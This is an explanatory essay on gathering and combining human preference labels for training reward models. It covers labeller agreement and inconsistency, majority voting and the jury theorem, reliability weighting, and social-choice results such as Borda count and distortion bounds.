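If labellers make their mistakes independently, agreement is a fair guide to accuracy. Two people who each pick the better answer 84% of the time will agree on about 73% of comparisons, including the few where both are wrong. But if both follow the same bad rule, they will agree more often even though their judgments are less accurate. For example, two labellers who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, including when the longer answer is worse.

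The labellers who preferred copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 project show how a quick test can replace a difficult judgement. The difficulty of the judgement may also explain why the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed so little. Three researchers scored how well summaries captured an article's main points, and no pair of them had a kappa above 0.27. The best-matched pair of screened MTurk workers reached 0.55. The workers may have been better at the job, or the researchers may have been weighing more things and so had more to disagree about.

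Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers did not guarantee that they would agree with each other. The unscreened InstructGPT labellers in the table agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did.

Developers sometimes deliberately narrow the question to make it easier to agree on. Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT's labellers to judge whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They thought that researching whether an answer was true would be difficult and subjective. The narrower question was sensible, since each comparison already took ten minutes. But labellers could all favour a false claim with a respectable-looking source, and the error would not lower the 73% agreement rate.

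### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Even an honest, attentive labeller working unaided may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's labels without first asking whether the labels record preferences. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. These respondents had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

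Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful various prompts were. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by the likely cause:

- 25 were "non-attitudes", where there was nothing much to have a preference about. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.
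- 14 were preferences that people seemed to have constructed on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from the same person, who could reasonably have found it balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Four suggested confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question.
- One looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

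The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings here, so the counts don't show how common each problem is. Their wider figure for PRISM is 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, but only 65 of these involved identical replies. People may have had good reasons for scoring the replies in the other 71 pairs differently.

PluriHarms compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might see real differences between some of them.

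Their most striking result concerns what happens after removing inconsistent raters. PluriHarms did not have people rate the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and used this measure:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. If someone's scores have a standard deviation of 30 in random sets but only 15 within a theme, the ratio is 15²/30², or 0.25.

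The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful, defined as scoring above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 did when they came only from the less consistent half. The more consistent half also rated prompts more harshly, scoring them 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about half as much.

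If inconsistent raters are more lenient, their errors don't cancel out, and a safety model trained on everyone's ratings will be too permissive. However, I doubt the measure isolates inconsistency. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about weapons counts as more consistent than one who gives 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 30 to a question about the history of gunpowder. The second rater is making a distinction a developer would want. Filtering on this measure could remove some of the most discerning raters and keep those who condemn a whole subject.

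The simulation also compared each half with the full group rather than with a random half. Some verdicts near the threshold of 50 would flip no matter which raters the researchers dropped.

The evidence from repeated items, such as scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting, is stronger because it doesn't depend on interpreting themes. It applies less directly to comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between two answers when one is clearly better, but they expect more trouble with political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted inconsistency poorly, so a developer can't use them to screen annotators when hiring. Their suggestions include leaving greetings out of preference datasets, asking about specific qualities and letting people answer "unsure".

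### Whether to throw weak labels away

OpenAI tried filtering the labels in its 2020 summarisation project, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. It tried dropping low-confidence labels and excluding the workers who agreed least with its researchers, and neither helped.

Random errors do limited damage to a reward model trained on pooled labels. Suppose 60% of careful labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and a quarter of all the labels come from people clicking at random. A is still chosen 57.5% of the time, so the model learns a smaller gap between the answers but ranks them correctly. Dropping careful labels along with the random ones would leave it less data to learn from. If that quarter of the labels comes instead from people who always choose the longer answer, and B is longer, A is chosen only 45% of the time and the model ranks B above A.

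Filtering can therefore help most when the weak labels lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe they do for harm. OpenAI's result doesn't rule this out. Its team had already trained its labellers and dismissed the worst performers, so the weakest who remained were probably still fairly good. The team also measured accuracy by how well the reward model predicted labellers' choices, and a bias that labellers share would appear in both the training labels and the test labels. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered ratings, and they say it remains an open question whether doing so would improve the model.

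Careful selection helped the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 project, but the project started with far more preference pairs than most developers can pay people to label, so it could discard about a third of them and still have enough.

For a developer with 50,000 comparisons, I would remove annotators who show no sign of reading the responses, such as those who fail easy gold questions and contradict themselves on obvious pairs, but keep those who merely disagree with the researchers. Giving doubtful labels less weight is gentler than deleting them. Before filtering more strictly, the developer could train one reward model with the doubtful labels and one without, then compare the two on a few hundred pairs that independent judges have had time to check properly.

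## Combining several people's labels on the same comparison

A developer who doubts a single label can pay several people to judge the same comparison and use the most common answer. Three labels cost three times as much as one, so the gain in accuracy has to be worth more than labeling two more comparisons once each.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, $n$, choose between two options, and each independently picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

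$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
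| 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% |

Adding more voters brings the majority's chance of being right ever closer to 100% if the voters do better than chance, but lowers it if they do worse, because the vote then reinforces the mistake that most of them are making.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a right answer exists, that each voter is more likely than not to pick it, and that voters' errors are independent. Preference labels can violate all three assumptions.

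There may be no right answer about which of two goldfish poems is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that judgements of taste might only express desires, but it allows for standards that people create themselves, as long as they do so before the vote. A developer could define the right answer as the one most people in some population would choose, which a panel's majority vote would then estimate. If 60% of the population prefers the poem in couplets, the majority of a random panel of three will choose it 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of eleven will choose it 75% of the time.

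Independence is hard to achieve even if labellers never speak to each other. They read the same instructions and the same two answers, so a passage that misleads one labeller will probably mislead others. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem. In it, large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

Suppose labellers are right 80% of the time on 85% of comparisons, but only 20% of the time on the other 15%, where the worse answer looks better. Each labeller is right 71% of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right 84% of the time, compared with about 93% if their errors were independent. Adding more labellers cannot raise this above 85%, because a larger majority is also more likely to get the misleading comparisons wrong.

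### How many crowd workers match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested MTurk workers on five language tasks that already had expert labels, collecting ten worker labels for each item.

In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and rated how positive or negative each headline was. The researchers averaged several workers' ratings and measured how closely the result matched experts' ratings. On average, it took four workers to match the experts' ratings as closely as another expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

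Voting also worked well on tasks with definite answers. When ten workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, their majority answer matched the expert label 94% of the time. The majority was right about whether one sentence followed from another 89.7% of the time, just below the 91% to 96% agreement that earlier studies had found among experts.

In the easiest task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and said whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or another country's leader. The majority answer differed from the expert label on one passage, where the expert label wrongly classed "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers labeled that passage correctly.

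All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. For one task, the researchers offered two cents for judging how similar the two words were in each of 30 pairs. A worker who took two minutes would have earned 60 cents an hour, so the crowd cost less than an expert partly because its pay was so low.

Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to recognise emotion in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, programs trained on one crowd worker's rating per headline did better on average than programs trained on one expert's ratings. They suggest this is because several people contribute to a set of crowd labels, so no single person's bias affects all of it. The programs all performed poorly and had only 100 headlines to learn from, so the result is only weak evidence that a developer can get some of the benefit of a crowd with one label per item.

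### OpenAI's test with three labels

OpenAI tried majority voting on part of the training data for its 2020 summarisation project. Two labellers who judged the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Five percentage points may seem a poor return for tripling the cost. But the researchers made mistakes too, so even a perfect labeller would often have disagreed with them. The jury theorem gives a way to estimate how much accuracy the vote really added. Suppose everyone is right with the same probability $p$ and makes errors independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

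$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

This gives $p \approx 0.83$. A majority of three such labellers is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

A researcher who is also right 83% of the time agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$$

The predicted agreement with the researchers is 78%, and OpenAI measured 77%. If the assumptions hold, voting cut the error rate from about 17% to 8%. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the researchers' own errors, since a perfect labeller would have agreed with them only 83% of the time.

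The close fit is evidence that voting removed real errors. Labellers would also agree 72% of the time if 44% of comparisons were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, but then a majority of three would agree with the researchers no more often than one labeller does. Labellers' accuracy may still have varied between comparisons. If a third of the pairs were obvious and people were right 70% of the time on the rest, the majority would be predicted to agree with the researchers 74% of the time. That is three points from the measured figure, a gap too small to rule this case out, since several other agreement rates in the project have standard errors of two to four points.

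The fit also does not show that the majority's choices were better, because the calculation counts a mistake as a right answer when labellers and researchers both make it.

Discussion can raise agreement more than a vote among three labellers can. It brought the researchers' agreement with each other to about 95%. Under the same assumptions, two separate panels that only voted would each need five to seven labellers to agree that often.

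The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who share their reasons each have more to go on, but their judgements also become more alike. Three labellers who have discussed a comparison therefore no longer provide three independent votes. A developer who wants both shared reasons and independent votes should collect the votes first, then have the labellers discuss the pairs on which they split.

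### One label or three

OpenAI still usually bought one label per comparison, in order to collect as many as possible. A rule of thumb helps explain why. Record a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If A is better and the labeller has error rate $e$, the label averages $1-2e$, with random noise around it. The number of labels needed to average out that noise grows as the signal shrinks, in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, so the value of one label is roughly

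$$\text{value} = (1-2e)^2$$

A perfect label is worth 1 and a coin toss is worth nothing. For labellers as accurate as OpenAI's appear to have been:

| What the developer buys | Error rate | Value per comparison | Value per label bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 17% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Majority of three | 8% | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Given 30,000 labels, labeling 30,000 comparisons once each is worth about 13,200 perfect labels, while taking a majority vote of three on each of 10,000 comparisons is worth about 7,200. The majority votes are more accurate, but they cover only a third as many prompts and answers, and pooling single labels across comparisons already averages out much of the noise.

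*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers. It analysed a training method that estimates each worker's reliability, and showed that with a large enough budget, one label per item is the best choice if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. The 83% accuracy implied by OpenAI's agreement rate is just above this threshold.

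In experiments, collecting one label per image worked best even when the labels were much less accurate. One experiment used 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers, either spread over all the photographs or concentrated on fewer, with up to nine labels each. The classifier made the fewest mistakes when each photograph had one label. Real crowd labels for another image collection gave the same result.

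The result depends on the training method. Khetan and colleagues also simulated a crowd in which only one worker in five knew the answers and the rest guessed. In that simulation, an older method did better with five labels per image than with one, because it needed overlapping labels to estimate which workers were reliable.

### When repetition pays

The rule of thumb assumes that a new comparison costs nothing except its label. This is nearly true when ordinary users supply the prompts and a model writes the answers, but far from true when a lawyer charges $20 to write each prompt. In the lawyer's case, if labels cost $1 each, a comparison with one label costs $21 and provides 0.021 units of value per dollar. With three labels it costs $23 and provides 0.031 units per dollar, about 50% more. For labellers with 83% accuracy, voting provides more value per dollar once the prompt and answers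 cost more than about twice as much as a label.

Collecting several labels per comparison also makes sense when no more comparisons are available. For example, a developer with only 200 real conversations about a rare drug interaction can get more information from them by having more people judge each one.

A developer can get the majority verdict of three people for less money by asking two first and paying a third only if the first two disagree. At OpenAI's 72% agreement rate, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per comparison instead of three.

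People also commonly pay for repeated labels on test sets, because an error in a test label makes a correct prediction count as wrong. A reward model that is right 90% of the time will score about 77% against single labels from people who are 83% accurate, and 84% against the majority vote of three such people, which is closer to its true accuracy.

But developers often only want to know which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to compare two classifiers is to spend the labelling budget on more items with one label each. The OpenAI figures show roughly why. Taking the majority of three labels per item would widen the measured gap between two models by about 28%, but the same budget would cover only a third as many items, which would increase the random error by about 73%. Repeated labels are more useful where each item has to be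 right, as with gold questions that can get a labeller dismissed.

Instead of having several people vote, a developer can get better labels by paying one person more to take greater care. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes experiments in which a high-quality label cost $1 and a weak one cost 10 cents. On average across five tasks with two possible answers, the best plan was to buy only weak labels with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture with budgets from $256 to just under $1,024, and only high-quality labels above that.

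The prices were arbitrary, so these thresholds can't guide a real budget. Even so, the argument for quantity holds only up to a point, because a model that has seen enough examples gains more from accurate labels than from additional ones. The rule of thumb doesn't account for this because it assumes that every error is random noise that more labels will average out.

### Working out who is reliable

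A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to weight people by their reliability when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene designed it for patient records, where doctors can record different things about the same patient.

The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating how reliable each person is. Suppose five labellers have judged the same six comparisons, choosing the left (L) or right (R) answer:

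| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | L | R | L |
| 2 | L | L | R | L | L | L |
| 3 | R | R | R | L | R | R |
| 4 | R | R | R | R | L | R |
| 5 | L | L | L | R | L | L |
| 6 | L | L | R | R | R | R |

1. **Estimate the answers.** The method starts from the majority vote, which gives R for comparison 6, by three votes to two.
2. **Estimate each labeller's reliability.** Ana, Ben and Cara match the majority on five comparisons out of six, so the odds that any one of them is right are 5 to 1. Dev and Eve match it on four, which gives odds of 2 to 1.
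3. **Estimate the answers again, using those odds.** For comparison 6, Ana and Ben's odds multiply to 5 × 5 = 25 in favour of L. The other three multiply to 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 in favour of R. The probability of L is 25/45, or 56%, so the verdict changes.
4. **Estimate reliability again.** Labellers now get partial credit when an answer is uncertain. Ana and Ben each get credit of 0.56 for choosing L on comparison 6, for example, and Cara, Dev and Eve get 0.44. Over all six comparisons, Ana and Ben's estimated accuracy rises to 91%, while Cara's falls to 74% and Dev's and Eve's to 57%.
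5. **Repeat until the estimates settle.** On the next pass, the probability of L on comparison 6 rises to 96%, and on the one after that it exceeds 99.9%.

Six comparisons are too few to justify that much confidence. The method produces it because Ana and Ben always agree, and it would rate two people who copied their answers from the same chatbot as equally reliable. Labellers need to label many more of the same comparisons before the estimates are informative, and even then the method assumes that their errors are independent.

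This example gives each labeller a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each labeller's error rate separately for each true answer, which matters when one answer is rare. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2.

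The method puts the probability of category 1 at only 11%, although two of the three labellers chose it. Those two wrongly choose category 1 for 40% and 30% of category 2 items, while the third misses only 10% of category 1 items. The same could happen when labellers mark answers as safe or unsafe and few are unsafe. It is less of a concern when they choose between a left and a right answer, if the developer shuffles the order.

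People who click at random end up with no influence on the result. Someone who always picks the wrong answer is useful, because the method can learn to reverse their choices. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones if too many people do this.

A developer with gold questions can measure reliability directly. Snow and colleagues weighted workers' votes by their record on items with known answers, using

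$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

in the simplest version. A worker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. With a fuller version that allowed for each worker's biases, they improved on plain voting by 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order.

Gains are smaller when people have labelled few items in common. Khetan and colleagues note that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, which leaves Dawid and Skene's method little room for improvement. They also tested the method on real image labels with about nine workers per image. A classifier trained on majority votes scored 0.433 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.447 when trained on Dawid and Skene's estimates and 0.512 when trained on the dataset's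 final, checked labels. The method is easy to try once the labels exist, since the labelling company Toloka includes it in a software toolkit, but in this test it closed less than a fifth of the gap between majority votes and checked labels.

### Reliability weighting for preference labels

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't work on most preference data, which has only one label per comparison. With no other labels to compare against, it rates every labeller as perfect. The method is also hard to test on public data. According to *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), public datasets typically don't have both several people's labels on the same items and a record of who gave each label, and cost may be one reason.

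Khetan and colleagues handle the lack of overlap by using the trained model's predictions in place of the majority vote. They train a classifier on the raw labels, check how often each worker agrees with it, and retrain with more weight on the workers who agree more. Two rounds were enough to improve results substantially. The same method could work for preference labels, with a reward model as the classifier, provided each labeller had judged many comparisons. It would also give less weight to a careful labeller with unusual tastes, which is a greater danger with poems than with photographs.

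A company that shows chatbot users two answers has even less control, because it can't make people repeat a comparison or answer gold questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose it about half the time. If $\mu$ is the rate at which attentive users choose the stronger model and $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

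$$P(\text{user chooses the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who clicks at random half the time would choose it 60% of the time. The company can therefore estimate each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model, and train only on labels from users above some threshold. Telling a fully attentive user from one who always clicks at random takes about 70 choices, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive.

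Developers who do have several labels per comparison can use them to decide how much each comparison should count. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that ordinary training treats a vote of three to two exactly like a vote of five to none. They apply Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers (A, B or a tie), drop the comparisons it judges to be ties, and weight the others by how strongly the reliable labellers agree:

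$$s = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

Here $q$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights differ. If the labellers are equally reliable, $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.03 for a three-to-two vote, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.51 when $\lambda$ is 1. The weight is never below one half, so even an evenly split comparison has at least half the influence of a unanimous one. The researchers report that adding their method to existing preference-training methods improved the resulting models.

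Chhan and colleagues tested another way of weighting labellers, which infers reliability from which labellers tend to agree with each other. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people choosing between clips of a walking robot, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels usually beat a majority vote, especially when some members of the crowd were much more accurate than others. The benefit should therefore be smaller for a vendor that has already screened out its weakest labellers.

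The simulated labellers all had a known true goal, so the researchers could count their errors, which isn't possible when real people disagree about poems. The same analysis can also reveal a group whose members consistently disagree with the majority but agree with each other. A developer can then examine that group's choices before deciding whether to give their labels less weight.

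## Fitting one reward model to everyone's labels

Most comparisons have only one label, so any averaging of labels has to happen inside the reward model. The model calculates every answer's score from its text using the same parameters, so training on a label for one pair of goldfish poems also shifts the scores of similar poems.

### How pooling cancels noise

Suppose a labeller prefers the poem in couplets but clicks on the other one by mistake. Training moves the parameters slightly the wrong way, and other people's labels on similar pairs move them back. If 60% of labellers prefer couplets, usually between 50% and 70% of 100 labels will favour couplets. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. Each label can come from a different pair of poems, provided the other differences between the poems vary at random.

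A reward model can be more reliable than the people it learned from. Suppose labellers pick the clearer of two explanations 70% of the time and choose the other by random mistake 30% of the time. A model that learns this pattern predicts a 70% chance that labellers will prefer the clearer explanation, so it always scores that explanation higher. The effect resembles a majority vote among everyone who judged a similar pair.

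Anthropic's work on its 2022 assistant provides some evidence of this. The company's researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model than with the crowdworkers whose labels trained it. The sample was only about 320 comparisons, so each agreement rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Bai and colleagues also suspected the sample was poor, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

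A second test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's reward models chose the better answer 86% of the time on its set of comparisons for testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research team had reported that people averaged 75% on the same set. Those people may have differed from the workers who supplied Anthropic's labels, so the comparison is rough.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled scores rank answers by their average value to people if each judgement reflects that average plus random noise, and the noise follows the same pattern for every answer. Passing moods and lapses of attention may roughly meet this condition, but differences in what people want usually don't, because they affect some answers much more than others.

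### What the scores measure when people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as who the labeller was. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the others. For a prompt with $m$ possible answers,

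$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The theorem states that answer $a$ gets a higher fitted score than answer $b$ exactly when $a$ has a higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited labels, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training settles when no small change to any score would lower the penalty. At that point, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, equals its win rate in the data. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so an answer that wins more often in the data must end up with a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in 1929, but he assumed that a single scale of scores produced the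 choices. The theorem holds without that assumption, so it also covers a crowd that disagrees.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers. Fifty-one of them rank A first, then B, then C. The other 49 rank B first, then C, then A. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so its count is 0.51. B gets 0.49 against A and 1 against C, which averages 0.745. C's count is 0.245. B receives the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to B.

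Solving for the fitted scores gives 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into predictions that fit none of the three pairs:

| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B is still a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours widely accepted answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this gives bland options an advantage. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but developers also train models to be cautious, and labellers may like bland answers, and the theorem doesn't show how much each of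 these causes contributes.

### How other answers change the winner

If the developer removes C from the example, A wins by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. B had been getting credit for beating C, which nobody ranks first.

C can have this effect even when it is rare. Suppose a model writes the answers and the developer pairs them at random for comparison. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the answers, however the rest divide between A and B. The winner can therefore depend on how often the model writes C.

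Language models make this problem likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that ten paraphrases count for about as much as one. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and different measures will produce different scores.

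Taking a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose several people judge each pair from answers A, B and C, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If majorities prefer A to B and A to C, A gets the highest score, because answers are now ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win. This is Copeland's voting rule. A developer who pays for repeated labels only to reduce mistakes might therefore end up training the model to prefer a different answer.

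Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they use one set of parameters for all answers. Sharing parameters cancels noise, but it can also make one group of comparisons distort the scores learned from another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when every labeller prefers the first. This is a constructed case, and unanimous labels are rare in practice, but it shows that a trained model may not behave as the Borda theorem describes.

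### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is a minor nuisance to them, but it could determine whether a low-income student can afford college. Every click counts equally, so training on the majority's labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

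The loss is easier to see with numbers. Suppose answers have values from 0 to 1:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

On average, people value B almost twice as much as A. But if everyone always chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60 to 40 and the reward model gives it the higher score.

More labels would not help. A second crowd could also choose A by 60 to 40 if 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. But in this crowd A really is better, with an average value of 0.80 against 0.24 for B. No method can distinguish the two crowds using only these choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons from people who choose consistently are not always enough to rank answers by average value.

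Inconsistency can preserve some of the missing information. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a sensitivity $\beta$ of 5. The first group barely prefers A, so its members choose A only 62% of the time. The second group strongly prefers B, so its members choose A less than 1% of the time. Overall,

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = 0.6 \times 0.622 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.38$$

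B now wins because people who care a lot report their preference reliably, while the others' labels partly cancel out. If sensitivity rises above about 16, the others become consistent enough for A to win again. A developer who asked each person the same question many times and kept only their most common choice would also get A. Noise helps the labels reflect intensity only if it shrinks as people care more, so labels from someone who clicks at random on every pair contain no information about intensity.

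It is debatable whether a model should aim for the highest average value. Doing so assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, and it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. Borda count gives extreme values less weight, which hurts the low-income students but could limit the influence of a few fanatics.

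### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose in the worst case. They call the measure distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average value achievable}}{\text{average value the trained model achieves}}$$

A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. As in the last example, values run from 0 to 1 and each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with sensitivity $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

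$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. They suggest a sensitivity of about 4.6, at which people pick their worst possible answer over their best possible one 1% of the time. The limit is then 2.34, so even the best method can promise only 43% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a hypothetical crowd in which 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At a sensitivity of 4.6, the minority's strong preference for the special answer almost exactly offsets the majority's mild preference against it, so every comparison comes out at about 50-50. The special answer is worth 0.19 on average and the others 0.08, but no amount of pooled data would show which one is special.

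Pooled reward models have a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst-case distortion of these models is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 at this sensitivity. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to twice the limit, or 4.69, which guarantees 21% of the achievable average. The bound can't be lowered much further, because at high sensitivity pooling has a distortion of nearly twice the limit for some crowds.

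These figures assume that training can move the model to any answer. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues found that pooled training can then do far worse, because distortion can grow exponentially with sensitivity. In their example, nearly everyone finds answer X mildly useful, a tiny minority loves answer Y, and most people like a third answer, Z, much more than either. The starting model almost never writes Z, but nearly all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y. The majority chooses Z each time, but the minority chooses Y over Z just often enough to give Y a higher score than X. Training can't move the model as far as Z, so the model ends up at Y, which almost nobody wants.

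A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to pooling. It shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores stays within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. Haghtalab worked on both papers, and their results are compatible. A developer can avoid the worst cases by having people compare answers from the model it is about to train.

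All these results concern the worst possible crowd, so they are of little use for estimating the loss in an ordinary dataset. They are more useful for comparing methods and for identifying practices that make a large loss possible, such as reusing comparisons from a very different model.

### Whether labellers gain by misreporting

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labellers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because lying can get them the outcome they prefer under Borda count. In the first example, 51 people prefer A but B wins. If 48 of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.745 to 0.505 and A would win with 0.51.

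Hired labellers rarely have much reason to try this. They may not know which company will use their labels, and they can lose work for giving unusual answers. They would also have to coordinate and know roughly how everyone else was voting. The risk is greater when the labels come from a product's own users, some of whom may want a chatbot to favour their side of a political dispute. It is also greater when a few people supply much of the data, as WebGPT's five busiest contractors did.

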